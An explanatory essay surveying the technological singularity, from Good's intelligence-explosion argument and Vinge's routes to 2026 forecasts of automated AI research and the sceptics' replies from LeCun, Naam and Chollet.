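# How far off is the singularity, and could human enhancement bring it sooner?

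## What the singularity means and which routes could lead to it

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point or period at which greater-than-human intelligence makes technological progress far faster and hard to foresee. That intelligence could belong to machines or to people with enhanced brains, though the second possibility gets less attention. Some AI developers think artificial intelligence will start the process within a few years, while sceptics think it is decades away or will never happen. Others think enhanced humans could start it before AI does, or hasten it. People disagree about dates partly because they use "singularity" for several different events.

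### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good supplied the central argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), a paper that later writers usually date to 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. In steps, his reasoning runs:

1. Suppose that people build an ultraintelligent machine.
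2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So the ultraintelligent machine is a better designer than the people who built it, and it can design a machine better than itself.
4. The new machine is a better designer again, and it can design one better still.
5. So there will be an "intelligence explosion", and human intelligence will fall far behind.

Steps 1 to 4 give a series of improving machines, but they don't establish how large each improvement is or how long it takes, so the improvements need not come ever faster. Good was therefore wrong to write that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers called the missing premise the proportionality thesis. It holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

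Chalmers also described how the premise could fail. If a 10% gain in intelligence yields only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, every machine is still better than its maker, but the total gain never exceeds about 21%. There could also be a ceiling on intelligence, or more intelligent systems could be no better at design. Sceptics object most strongly to this premise. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad rejects the whole hypothesis because he finds its growth assumptions scientifically implausible. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), the economists Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues dispute Good's "unquestionably", arguing that diminishing returns or a bottleneck could prevent the explosion.

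Chalmers supports the claim that progress would be fast with a separate premise about hardware. Suppose that computer speed doubles with every two years of design work, and that the designers are programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years, the second takes one, the third takes six months, and an infinite number of doublings fits into four years. This growth curve has a vertical asymptote, meaning that speed goes to infinity at a finite date. Chalmers concedes that physics rules out infinite speed, but he sees little reason to think that human brains are near the physical limits. The idea also doesn't depend on an asymptote. The philosopher Toby Ord shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that growth can be faster than exponential without one, and that much depends on the generation time, which is how long each cycle of improvement takes.

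### Vinge's four routes

Good wrote only about machines. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, widened the idea and named it. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* dates his first printed use of the word "singularity" to an opinion piece in *Omni* magazine in January 1983. According to the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, John von Neumann had earlier spoken in conversation of accelerating progress approaching "some essential singularity" in human affairs, but von Neumann seems to have had ordinary technical progress in mind. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. Without it, he thought, there would only be a surplus of technical riches that nobody could absorb.

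Vinge's case for a sharp break rests on an analogy with evolution. Animals adapt mostly at the pace of natural selection, which tests ideas by letting creatures live or die. Humans can test ideas in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that could run such tests at much higher speeds still would, he thought, differ from present-day humans as much as humans differ from other animals. He listed four ways in which such minds could come about:

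- Engineers build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, "wake up" as a superhuman entity.
- Links between people and computers become so close that the users count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

He then said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He based this range on the steady improvement of computer hardware. By his account, only the first three routes depend largely on hardware, so the range has little bearing on biological enhancement, for which he offered no comparable trend. He did think amplifying human minds was probably an easier route than pure AI.

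Vinge also wrote that if the singularity were not coming, people would see hardware progress level off in the early 2000s, because engineers had failed to automate the design work that keeps it going. They would have very powerful machines but no runaway improvement. In that scenario, Good's loop breaks because the machines never become good enough at designing machines.

### Three senses of one word

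The word "singularity" had come to mean different things by the time Eliezer Yudkowsky sorted its uses into three schools in a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), a nonprofit that supported his work.

The first school, which he associated with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, holds that technological change accelerates. New technology helps people develop more technology, so the coming decades will bring more change than past decades did. In the strong form of this view, technology follows smooth curves that forecasters can use to predict when AI will arrive.

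Vinge's school, which Yudkowsky called the event horizon, holds that people can't reliably predict what smarter minds will do. For example, a person would have to play chess as well as Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, to predict where it will move. In the strong version of this view, the future is completely unpredictable once smarter-than-human minds exist.

The remaining school is Good's intelligence explosion. Informally, this means each improvement in capability speeds the next, so that years of progress take months or less.

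Yudkowsky argued that the moderate versions support one another but the strong ones contradict one another. Anyone who extends today's hardware trend to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, is predicting what the second school considers unpredictable. The same forecast also assumes a steady pace, which the third school expects to end, so evidence for one sense of the singularity can be evidence against another.

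Even "intelligence explosion" has more than one meaning. In a later reply to his critics, Chalmers defined it as a rapid rise to superintelligence in which each generation of systems creates a more intelligent one. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, which is a far more demanding condition. Someone could reject an explosion in that sense and still expect a decade's worth of progress in a single year.

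### The claim that it has already begun

In July 2026 two of the best-known people in the AI industry said the singularity was under way. Elon Musk, who had been making the argument since January, posted "We are in the Singularity" on July 22. Three days later Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said on a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had been more guarded in May, saying humanity was in the "foothills" of the singularity.

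Reporters interpreted Altman's claim differently. Fortune (2026) took the singularity to be the point when AI surpasses humans. Zahn (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* for ABC News, took it to be the point when AI can improve itself. These two claims need different evidence. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, quoted in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, complained that none of the executives had defined the term.

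The singularity is easy to accept if it just means accelerating change, but that is a weak claim, since technology had been accelerating long before 2026. If it means a limit to prediction, people living through it may be unable to check whether they have reached that limit. The philosopher Nick Bostrom compared this to falling into a black hole, where the traveller crosses the event horizon and everything looks the same as before.

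The claim goes beyond the public evidence if it refers to an intelligence explosion. Altman had been more careful a year earlier. Shivam's *AI singularity explained* pointed out that Altman's June 2025 essay described only a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement, the repeated use of a system's abilities to build a better version of itself. In August 2026, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*, humans still chose the research goals, validated the results and ran the computing infrastructure. Cunningham and colleagues estimated in September that the feedback was strengthening but not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration. Musk's supporting remark that AI is "already superhuman at many things" doesn't show that an intelligence explosion is under way, because a system can be superhuman at a task, as a pocket calculator is at arithmetic,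 without being able to improve itself.

Some of the rebuttals are flawed too. In *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*, Riemer and Peter (2026) object that today's models cannot change their own internal settings while running, and that making a smarter model takes a new training run, which humans initiate. The second point is a fair reply to Altman, but the first is irrelevant because Good's machine only had to design a successor, not rewrite itself, and a model with frozen settings could in principle do that. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* likewise ties full recursive self-improvement to systems that can fully build their own successors.

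Riemer and Peter also argue that human and machine intelligence don't fall on a single scale, so "surpass" has no clear meaning. Chalmers had already tried to avoid relying on such a scale. On his account, an explosion needs only one self-amplifying ability, such as programming skill, where systems with more of it are better at making systems with more of it. Other abilities would then explode only to the extent that they correlate with that one, which he thought more plausible for the ability to do science than for the ability to be happy. This answers the objection, but it means an explosion in programming skill might leave much of human competence unmatched.

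### The milestones that people date

Forecasters rarely put a date on "the singularity". They date narrower events, usually one of these four, which most accounts of an AI-driven singularity place in this order:

| Milestone | What is true once it arrives |
|---|---|
| Artificial general intelligence (AGI) | AI matches skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work |
| Full automation of AI research | AI systems can do all the work of building better AI systems without human help |
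| Self-sustaining acceleration | AI progress keeps speeding up even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stop growing |
| Superintelligence | An intellect far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field |

AGI and the singularity are separate milestones and need separate dates. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in March 2026 that AGI had in effect already arrived, and he later dismissed talk of the singularity as "made up". The two statements are consistent because reaching the first milestone doesn't imply reaching the second. Kurzweil also separates them, putting human-level machine intelligence at around 2029 and the merging of human and machine intelligence at around 2045.

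Cost and institutions could delay the automation of research after AGI arrives. Cunningham and colleagues count research as automatable only when AI can do it as well as human researchers at equal cost, and they add that slow adoption or regulation could keep people doing the research even then. But Chalmers notes that a system well below human level overall might still be able to improve itself, in which case automated AI research could come before AGI and help produce it.

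Automated research would not necessarily lead to self-sustaining acceleration, which is the same gap as in Good's argument. Even if AI systems did all the research, each advance might be harder than the last, or the systems might have to wait for experiment compute, the computing power that researchers use to test ideas. Acceleration could also begin before full automation, because it requires only that AI progress speed up without any growth in the human workforce, and this could happen while people still do some of the research.

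An acceleration can also end before it reaches superintelligence. Cunningham and colleagues allow for growth spurts, in which the feedback is strong enough to sustain acceleration for a while and then weakens. They also distinguish narrow capabilities from broad ones, since AI could become very good at the benchmarks of AI research without improving much at other valuable work. The word "superintelligence" is also ambiguous. Vinge called a human-equivalent mind that only runs faster "weakly" superhuman, and doubted that speed alone would achieve much, since a thousand years of a dog's thinking might never produce one human insight. A forecast of "superintelligence" could refer to this faster mind or to a different kind of mind, whose arrival is harder to predict.

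### Human enhancement and its routes

AGI and automated AI research are milestones on the AI road only. People could in principle reach greater-than-human intelligence without passing either of them.

Human enhancement means raising human cognitive ability above its normal range by genetic, electronic or chemical means. Vinge's name for it was intelligence amplification, though he used the term more loosely, so that a person with a PhD and a good workstation already counted. Chalmers handles the obvious puzzle, that an enhanced human is still a human, by fixing the baseline at current human standards. Anyone far enough above that baseline has greater-than-human intelligence, whatever their species. The main routes are these:

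- **Genetic enhancement:** parents choose among embryos, or doctors edit an embryo's genes, to favour variants that go with higher cognitive ability.
- **Brain implants:** surgeons place electronics in the brain that extend its functions or connect it directly to a computer.
- **Drugs:** people take substances that improve memory, attention or other mental functions.
- **Whole brain emulation:** engineers build a computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to think as that brain does.

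Emulation is a borderline case, because the result is software. Chalmers points out that it does not raise intelligence by itself, since a more faithful copy of a brain is no cleverer than the original. The advantage would have to come from running the copy faster, running many copies together, or altering them.

Like Good's machine, enhanced people could improve themselves repeatedly, using their greater ability to find better methods of enhancement. This route also depends on the proportionality thesis, which is just as open to doubt here. Chalmers suspected that any enhancement which keeps a biological brain at its core would be at best the first stage of an explosion, because biology limits how fast such a brain can run and perhaps how well it can think. Genetic enhancement also has a longer generation time than implants or drugs, because an enhanced child has to grow up first, while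 a new implant or drug can go to an adult who is already doing research.

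## The view that AI will start an intelligence explosion within a few years

People who expect AI to start an intelligence explosion soon put great weight on how quickly each AI system can help build the next. Unlike an enhanced child, a new AI system doesn't have to grow up, so a company can put it to work on its successor as soon as training ends. The company can also run as many copies of it as its computers can handle.

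*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026) is the most prominent statement of this view. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI research, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. They use "intelligence explosion" in the informal sense, which doesn't require capabilities to become infinite. They focus on software because developers can use a better algorithm almost immediately, while better chips usually require years of manufacturing and construction.

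They also expect AI research to be among the first kinds of work that AI takes over, because most of it happens on computers and it has many clear measures of success. The companies that build AI have unmatched data on how their staff do it, and whoever automates it first gains a large advantage over competitors.

### From thousands of researchers to millions

The proposed mechanism is a loop in which AI systems become good enough at AI research to enlarge the research workforce, which then builds better AI systems that enlarge it further. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary from GovAI, where Chan works, says that only thousands of people now do frontier AI research and that copies of an AI researcher could add the equivalent of millions.

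The millions come from a short calculation. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The number of researchers a company could in effect employ is the number of tokens its computers can generate in a day divided by the number an AI system needs to do one researcher's day of work. The inputs here are rough, illustrative estimates that Chan and colleagues use for OpenAI.

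| Quantity | Illustrative value |
|---|---|
| Tokens the company can generate per day | 10 trillion |
| Tokens per researcher-day of work | 500,000 |
| Equivalent number of researchers | 20 million |

Chan and colleagues allow for an error of about ten times in either direction, so their range is 2 million to 200 million AI researchers. The argument would hold even if the estimate were a thousand times too high, because the company would still have 20,000 AI researchers, more than the thousands of people that frontier companies employ now.

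The token figure is the weakest input because it measures how much the models wrote in runs of up to eight hours on a research benchmark, not whether they completed a day of expert work. The calculation also assumes that an expert-level system will cost about as much to run as today's systems, but the first one could cost far more.

Twenty million researchers wouldn't make progress thousands of times faster either, because many would duplicate each other's work or wait for experiment compute. Chan and colleagues leave the size of the speed-up open, but they say AI progress would probably slow dramatically with a tenth as many researchers as today. That is plausible, but if progress requires both researchers and computing power, losing most of the researchers could slow it greatly even if adding many more would speed it up only a little.

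The feedback loop is complete when the larger AI workforce makes AI cheaper to run or more capable. Past estimates suggest that the price of running a model at a fixed level of ability has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the task. At those rates, a fixed budget would support 100 times as many AI researchers after between eight months and two years. These rates overstate what software improvements alone can do, because part of the price fall came from better hardware.

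Chan and colleagues also calculate how fast progress could become after full automation. Software improvements currently halve the computing power needed to train a system of a given ability about every 4.5 months. Under their assumptions, each later halving would take about 76% as long as the one before it, so the ninth would take about two weeks, and all nine would take about 17 months. Progress would then be more than ten times as fast as it is today.

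The 17 months are counted from full automation, not from 2026. The calculation leaves out every bottleneck except diminishing returns, and it relies on historical estimates of how much progress extra research effort brings. For two of the three research fields behind those estimates, the uncertainty range includes values at which progress would fade instead of accelerating.

### How much the authors claim

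The authors make their firmest prediction in the abstract, where they write that AI systems are on track to automate most AI research and development within a few years, "and possibly all of it". In the body of the paper, they write that people should take full automation within that time seriously. They are more cautious still about an intelligence explosion, writing only that automation "could" trigger one, and they give no probability.

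Their confidence also varies with the obstacle. They think diminishing returns would not prevent an explosion, but acknowledge that this finding depends on limited data and simplified models. They call the evidence on computing power mixed, because nobody outside the companies knows whether experiments must grow along with the largest training runs to stay useful. A shortage of data could matter more in biology, where feedback is slow, than in AI research, where a program can test a change quickly. They have only indirect evidence that hard-to-automate tasks need not stop the process, and no direct evidence on how much it would be slowed by waiting for training runs, which can last three months or more.

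They conclude that there is a "coherent pathway" to an explosion that fits the existing evidence. They accept Cunningham and colleagues' estimate that the productivity gains from automation have not yet reached the necessary threshold, and they think newer systems are probably approaching it. The coverage left out some of this caution. In the Axios article *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, Olson (2026) reported them as saying that self-improving models "will create" an explosion, though he wrote later in the article that they consider it far from certain.

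They also caution that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because people would still have to run physical experiments, build supply chains for specialised materials and comply with regulations. An explosion in AI capability could therefore happen without an equally sudden change in medicine or manufacturing.

### The dated forecasts

Chan and colleagues mention one date, mid-2028. Others have committed themselves further. Clark's 2026 essay, *Automating AI Research*, gave odds on AI building its own successor. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI repeated its aim of building an automated AI researcher, which Fortune (2026) described as a system that could set its own research questions. The forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland gave medians in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). A median is the date by which a forecaster thinks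 an event is as likely as not to have happened.

| Forecaster | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Clark | A frontier model can train its own successor without human involvement | About 30% for 2027, about 60% by the end of 2028 |
| OpenAI | An automated AI researcher | Company target of March 2028 |
| Chan and colleagues | AI completes AI research projects that take months | Mid-2028, from "tentative extrapolations" |
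| Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | A leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Median of mid-2028, as of April 2026 |
| Lifland, AI Futures Project | The same event | Median of mid-2030, as of April 2026 |

These forecasts disagree more than their dates suggest. The AI Futures Project forecasts an "automated coder", which falls short of full automation of AI research because a company without programmers might still need people to decide which experiments to run. Yet Lifland expects the automated coder about a year and a half after the date by which Clark thinks full automation is more likely than not. None of these events is an intelligence explosion, since a model could train its own successor without that successor being much better.

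Clark bases his forecast on what AI researchers spend their time doing. He says the field advances mainly when people scale up a system that works, fix what breaks and scale it up again. He considers most of this work engineering, and thinks AI can already do much or perhaps all of that engineering. He points to tests of specific skills, such as reproducing the results of published papers, where the best score on the hardest tasks rose from about 21.5% to 95.5% in a little over a year. He gives 2027 only a 30% chance because, he concedes, AI has not yet produced a transformative new idea.

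Clark also thinks that if automated AI research hasn't arrived by the end of 2028, this will reveal a fundamental deficiency in the current approach to AI, which people will have to overcome with new inventions. It is good that he said this in advance, but a failed forecast would be harder to interpret than he suggests, because governments could restrict the research or companies could pause it even if the technology was adequate.

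OpenAI's 2028 date is a target, and the company hasn't said how likely it is to meet it. Harvey (2025) reports in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028* that OpenAI gave the date in an October 2025 livestream, where it also promised an intern-level research assistant by September 2026. Fortune reported that OpenAI announced this assistant on schedule. That is some evidence in favour of the 2028 date, but OpenAI defined "intern" itself and used its own metrics to judge whether it had built one. An intern also works under human direction, while the researcher planned for 2028 would have to work with little of it.

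The AI Futures Project updated its forecasts in August 2026 and described the new dates as slightly earlier than those from April. Kokotajlo adopted the model's date for the automated coder, moved one month forward. Brendan Halstead, a third forecaster, thought the model was too confident and lowered its 70% odds of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%. A reader commenting on the project's post quoted November 2028 as Kokotajlo's new median for AI that at least matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

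The August update also changed what the dates mean. They are now estimates for development that goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it. Anyone who expects regulation or a long pause would therefore expect later dates.

### How a trend becomes a date

Forecasters get a date by extending a measured trend and then deciding what level counts as the milestone. Chan and colleagues use the time horizon, which is the length of task that AI completes at a given success rate. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures task length by how long skilled people take. The horizon at 50% success doubled about every seven months at first and has doubled about every three months since 2024.

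Small differences in the doubling time greatly change the forecast. Clark puts the horizon at about 12 hours in early 2026. If it doubles every four months, as Kokotajlo estimated in April, it reaches about 1,500 hours by mid-2028, or nine months of full-time work. If it doubles every three months, it reaches nearly four years of full-time work. At the older rate of seven months, it reaches only about 190 hours, or just over a month of work. "Months-long projects by mid-2028" is therefore a reasonable reading of the trend, but only if the faster growth continues for another two years.

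The other step is harder to justify, because nobody knows what horizon would let a company do without its programmers. In April, Kokotajlo cut the horizon he required, at an 80% success rate, from three years to one because a new Anthropic model had impressed him. This was one of several changes that moved his median forecast for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The AI Futures Project later called the uncertainty about this threshold a "huge" weakness of the method, and in August it gave the most weight to a different measure.

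That measure is coding uplift, or how many times faster software engineers work with AI than without it. Kokotajlo estimates that uplift is now 2x, and that the automated coder corresponds to 20x. The simple version of the method assumes that the gain above 1x doubles every five months. The gain must rise from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. With a start date of August 2026, the method puts the automated coder in May 2028.

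The starting value is very uncertain. METR found an uplift of 1.04x to 1.2x in one study, but it thinks this is an underestimate because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. If the true value were 1.04x, the same method would give a date in spring 2030. A survey of Anthropic's staff gave an average of 4x, which would bring the date forward to autumn 2027.

The evidence for the growth rate is even weaker. It comes partly from two Anthropic surveys, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. But the earlier number is a median among some of the heaviest users of the company's coding tool, and the later one is a geometric mean, so the surveys don't measure quite the same thing. Kokotajlo allows for some of this by choosing a slower doubling time than the surveys imply.

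The AI Futures Project also uses two other forecasting methods. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The other compares events with *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues wrote in April 2025, when they thought 2027 was the most likely year for AGI, though their median estimates were somewhat later. The project estimates that events are moving at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. At 75%, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% it would arrive in early 2028.

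Kokotajlo is more confident because the methods based on time horizon, uplift and revenue give similar dates. Their agreement deserves only a little weight, because the same people chose the inputs for all of them and acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. The trends are also connected, since more capable models raise both revenue and uplift. If progress in AI slowed, all the methods would probably be wrong in the same direction.

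Progress after the automated coder depends on different skills. Kokotajlo and Lifland disagree most about how quickly AI will acquire research taste, the ability to judge which experiments are worth running. Lifland told readers of the AI Futures Project that putting his own estimate into Kokotajlo's model lengthens the time from automated coder to superintelligence from 1 year to 1.75 years.

Forecasters moved their dates again in November 2026, after METR published a report from inside Anthropic. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz put the chance of AI that fully automates AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, which he presented as more cautious than the AI Futures Project's latest view. He thought some people were overreacting by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than a possibility. He warned that when growth is exponential, a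 small change in its rate can move the date a long way.

### Whether the forecasters have an interest in the answer

Many people who make these predictions work for companies that benefit when others believe them. A company that seems close to automating research can attract investors and staff more easily, and Clark says organisations with that goal have hundreds of billions of dollars behind them. According to the newsletter *2027*, Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google's parent company, told shareholders on an earnings call in October 2026 that he expected recursive self-improvement to speed up Google's work over the next year.

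Four of the September paper's authors list OpenAI, Anthropic or Microsoft as an affiliation. Dawn Song is listed under the University of California, Berkeley, but she is also Meta's vice president of AI research, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Stan's *The window for action may close* (2026). The paper's central figures on automation also come from Anthropic.

Defenders of the paper can reply that the other 17 authors list affiliations only with universities, research institutes and policy organisations. Stan notes that the authors wrote in a personal capacity. They ask governments to consider measures that would be costly for the companies, including on-site independent auditors, limits on how fast capabilities may rise, and ways to halt particular research. OpenAI had already paused training of its most capable models when the paper came out. It would be odd for senior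 staff to ask for restrictions on their companies' product if the companies only wanted to impress investors.

This is a good answer to the charge that the forecasters are insincere, but they could still be biased. Someone who spends every day at an AI company may overestimate its progress, even if they also call for restraint. Outsiders who take the risks seriously are sometimes much more sceptical of the dates AI companies predict. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research gave Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027 only about a 6% chance, under his own definition of the term.

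Agreement among independent sources is also weaker evidence when they use the same data. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body with no product to sell, warned the prime minister that using AI to build AI could markedly speed up progress as early as 2027. Inc. Russia (2026) reported that the institute's letter, published on November 30, drew on data from OpenAI and Anthropic as well as independent researchers. The institute's leaders acknowledged that they did not know when or how much progress would accelerate, and that many of their statistics came from the developers' internal assessments.

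## The view that it is decades away or will not happen

Sceptics reject these forecasts for different reasons, and some of them disagree with each other as much as they disagree with Clark or Kokotajlo. Chalmers put the case for an explosion into three premises, which make it easier to see where each sceptic objects:

1. People will build AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. Soon afterwards, there will be AI more intelligent than any human.
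3. Soon after that, there will be superintelligence, which he defined as AI at least as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse.

Someone can accept all three of the argument's premises and still think the singularity is far off, because Chalmers allowed centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others. In 2010 he wrote that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

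The second premise is the easiest to defend. If people reach human-level AI through machine learning, they can probably go further by improving the learning algorithm or running it longer. The best-known objections are to the first and third premises.

### Present methods lack something essential

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, thinks language models are the wrong route to human-level AI. In his view, a system that learns by predicting text doesn't acquire a good model of the physical world, and it can't plan reliably without one. Gary Marcus has argued for years that neural networks are unreliable outside the range of their training data and that AI also needs explicit symbols and rules. In 2026 he was still disputing the industry's claims about the singularity.

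People who expect rapid progress also see some of these weaknesses. The futurist Ramez Naam says that even the most powerful models need far more training data than humans do, struggle to learn reliably from experience, and fail in surprising ways at tasks people find easy. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* suggests that AI will probably need new approaches before it can learn as much as people do from the same amount of data.

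Companies can partly avoid this problem in mathematics and coding, because checking an answer is easier than finding it. An AI system can generate a huge number of problems, keep the ones whose answers are verified as correct, and train on those. Games are easier still, and DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours of training by playing against itself. This method works poorly when nobody can check the result quickly.

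Still, recent progress makes it hard to argue that current methods are close to their limit. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, points out that in 2023 a language model couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. By autumn 2026 OpenAI was reporting an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. A proof is the kind of result that a computer can check, so this doesn't refute LeCun. But anyone who claims that current methods are limited should now specify what they can't do and why.

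Chalmers pointed out that the pioneers of one AI method after another made optimistic predictions that didn't look unreasonable at the time, and were then disappointed. He thought this record should make people more cautious about the next prediction, though he still expected AI to succeed eventually.

Even if LeCun is right that something is missing, the length of the delay depends on whether today's models can help find it. Patel argues that AI research resembles the mathematics AI is already good at, because both reward persistence and connecting ideas from neighbouring fields. If so, today's models could help discover the method that replaces them, and the search might delay an intelligence explosion by only a few years. If the search requires judgement that current models lack, the delay could be decades.

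### Capable AI with slow effects

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. Their argument doesn't depend on AI progress stalling. They distinguish between the invention of new methods, the development of useful products, and the adoption of those products by people and organisations. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. They consider electricity and the internet normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant.

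In his case for multi-decade timelines, also from 2025, Ege Erdil doubts that software research alone could drive an intelligence explosion, because researchers also need computing power for their experiments.

A hospital that takes ten years to adopt AI doesn't stop an AI company from using AI to design its next model. Narayanan and Kapoor could be right about hospitals and factories even if an intelligence explosion took place inside a few companies. Chan and colleagues accept that the effects outside those companies might be slow. If Erdil is right, however, the explosion itself is much less likely.

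Noah Smith, who writes Noahpinion, doubts that the economic effects would be smooth. He cites research on electrification and computer-controlled machines to argue that a technology does little until it becomes worth adopting, then quickly raises productivity wherever people adopt it. The whole economy can still change slowly, because firms reach that point at different times. Decades of gradual national growth could therefore include sudden changes in particular industries.

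### Self-improvement without a runaway

Naam agrees with the AI companies on more points than the other sceptics do. He expects AI to improve extremely quickly compared with almost any other technology, and to improve itself autonomously at some point. But he doubts that this will lead to runaway improvement. In September 2026 he divided AI self-improvement into five types.

| Type | What happens | Naam's assessment in September 2026 |
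|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI makes human researchers and engineers more productive | Real progress |
| 2 | AI works with more autonomy, as when powerful models train and improve smaller ones, but returns diminish | Real progress |
| 3 | Autonomy increases further, but returns still diminish | No clear evidence, despite strong claims from Alibaba |
| 4 | Autonomy increases further still, and returns still diminish | Certainly not seen yet |
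| 5 | Returns accelerate, and the loop runs away to superintelligence | Doubtful without a major conceptual breakthrough |

The important difference between the fourth and fifth types is in the returns. Naam thinks current evidence points to diminishing returns no matter how much of the research AI takes over, and he estimates that the loop would have to be 5–10 times stronger just to sustain itself. He also cites internal OpenAI data in which the company's models reliably complete only short research tasks without help.

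Other writers reach similar conclusions. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whose work Noahpinion summarises, found that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of progress has become more expensive. They estimated an economic model of self-improvement and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert predicts that models will become central to AI development, but that adding more agents and computing power will produce more and more waste and repetition.

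Lambert's prediction matters because the case for an explosion depends on huge numbers of AI researchers. Patel calculates that an automated researcher would do about 50 times as much work per week as a human, because it works about ten times as fast and never stops for nights or weekends. That is a reasonable estimate of its work, but not of the progress it would make. A commenter on *Rebooting the singularity* objected that human researchers bring different ideas and training, while copies of one AI system are identical. Companies could vary the copies' instructions or train several different models, but a million copies would still probably be worth much less than a million independent researchers. Naam similarly argued in a follow-up post that swarms of AI agents are less effective than many people believe.

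Naam's weakest point is his claim that there is no sign yet of AI progress speeding up. In a later report from inside Anthropic, METR found an acceleration in late 2025 that faster growth in training compute didn't explain, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of it. This is some evidence against Naam's claim, but it doesn't settle the matter, because METR used Anthropic's own measure of capability and data that outsiders can't check. It also doesn't show that the acceleration is self-sustaining.

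He had already admitted that he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. He also conceded that AI is already superhuman in some areas where computers can check the results, such as games, and is becoming so in the most formal parts of mathematics. Smith, who published Naam's post and calls himself agnostic, thinks that AI will become superhuman in most fields within a fairly small number of years even if it keeps improving at its current, steady pace. So someone can reject an explosion without believing that superhuman AI is decades away.

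### Chollet's argument that intelligence depends on its environment

François Chollet, who created the deep learning software Keras, made a more fundamental objection in 2017. He argued that intelligence depends on a body, an upbringing, a culture and a set of problems as well as a brain, so improving the brain alone won't achieve much. His essay circulates under two titles. One describes an intelligence explosion as impossible, but the Lifeboat Foundation reposted the essay as *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*, which suits his arguments better.

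Yudkowsky answered Chollet's essay passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He argued only that Chollet's reasons don't rule out an explosion, not that one will happen.

Chollet's most technical argument uses the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no problem-solving method beats random chance when averaged over every possible problem. He concluded that general intelligence does not exist. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson considered the theorem trivial and was annoyed when people used it to draw conclusions about AI. Most possible problems are random noise with no pattern to find, and nobody needs an AI system to solve those.

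Yudkowsky illustrated this with coin flips. If every possible bias was equally likely at the start, and a coin has since landed heads M times and tails N times, Laplace's rule gives the probability of heads on the next flip as (M + 1) / (M + N + 2). After four heads and no tails, it gives tails a probability of one in six. A fixed rule that always gives heads a 73% chance does slightly better if the coin really has that bias, but much worse with most other coins. A person is more general still, and will notice a repeating pattern of heads, tails, tails, where Laplace's rule only gives an estimate that approaches one-third for heads. None of these methods can predict a fair coin, but some work in many more environments than others, and an intelligence explosion requires only this practical kind of generality.

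Chollet also argued that a human brain in an octopus's body might never learn to control eight limbs. Yudkowsky replied that even if a mind needs some experience of a new environment, it might not need much. His example was AlphaGo Zero, which in three days taught itself to play the board game Go far better than any human, without studying human games.

Another of Chollet's arguments is that if intelligence gave its owner great power, the cleverest humans would already have taken over the world, and they haven't. This argument is weak because all humans have much the same kind of brain. No one could have predicted from the achievements of the cleverest chimpanzee that humans could reach the Moon. Yudkowsky also denied that limits on individual humans apply to machines, since a machine reinvented Go strategy alone and then beat the best players, which no person could have done.

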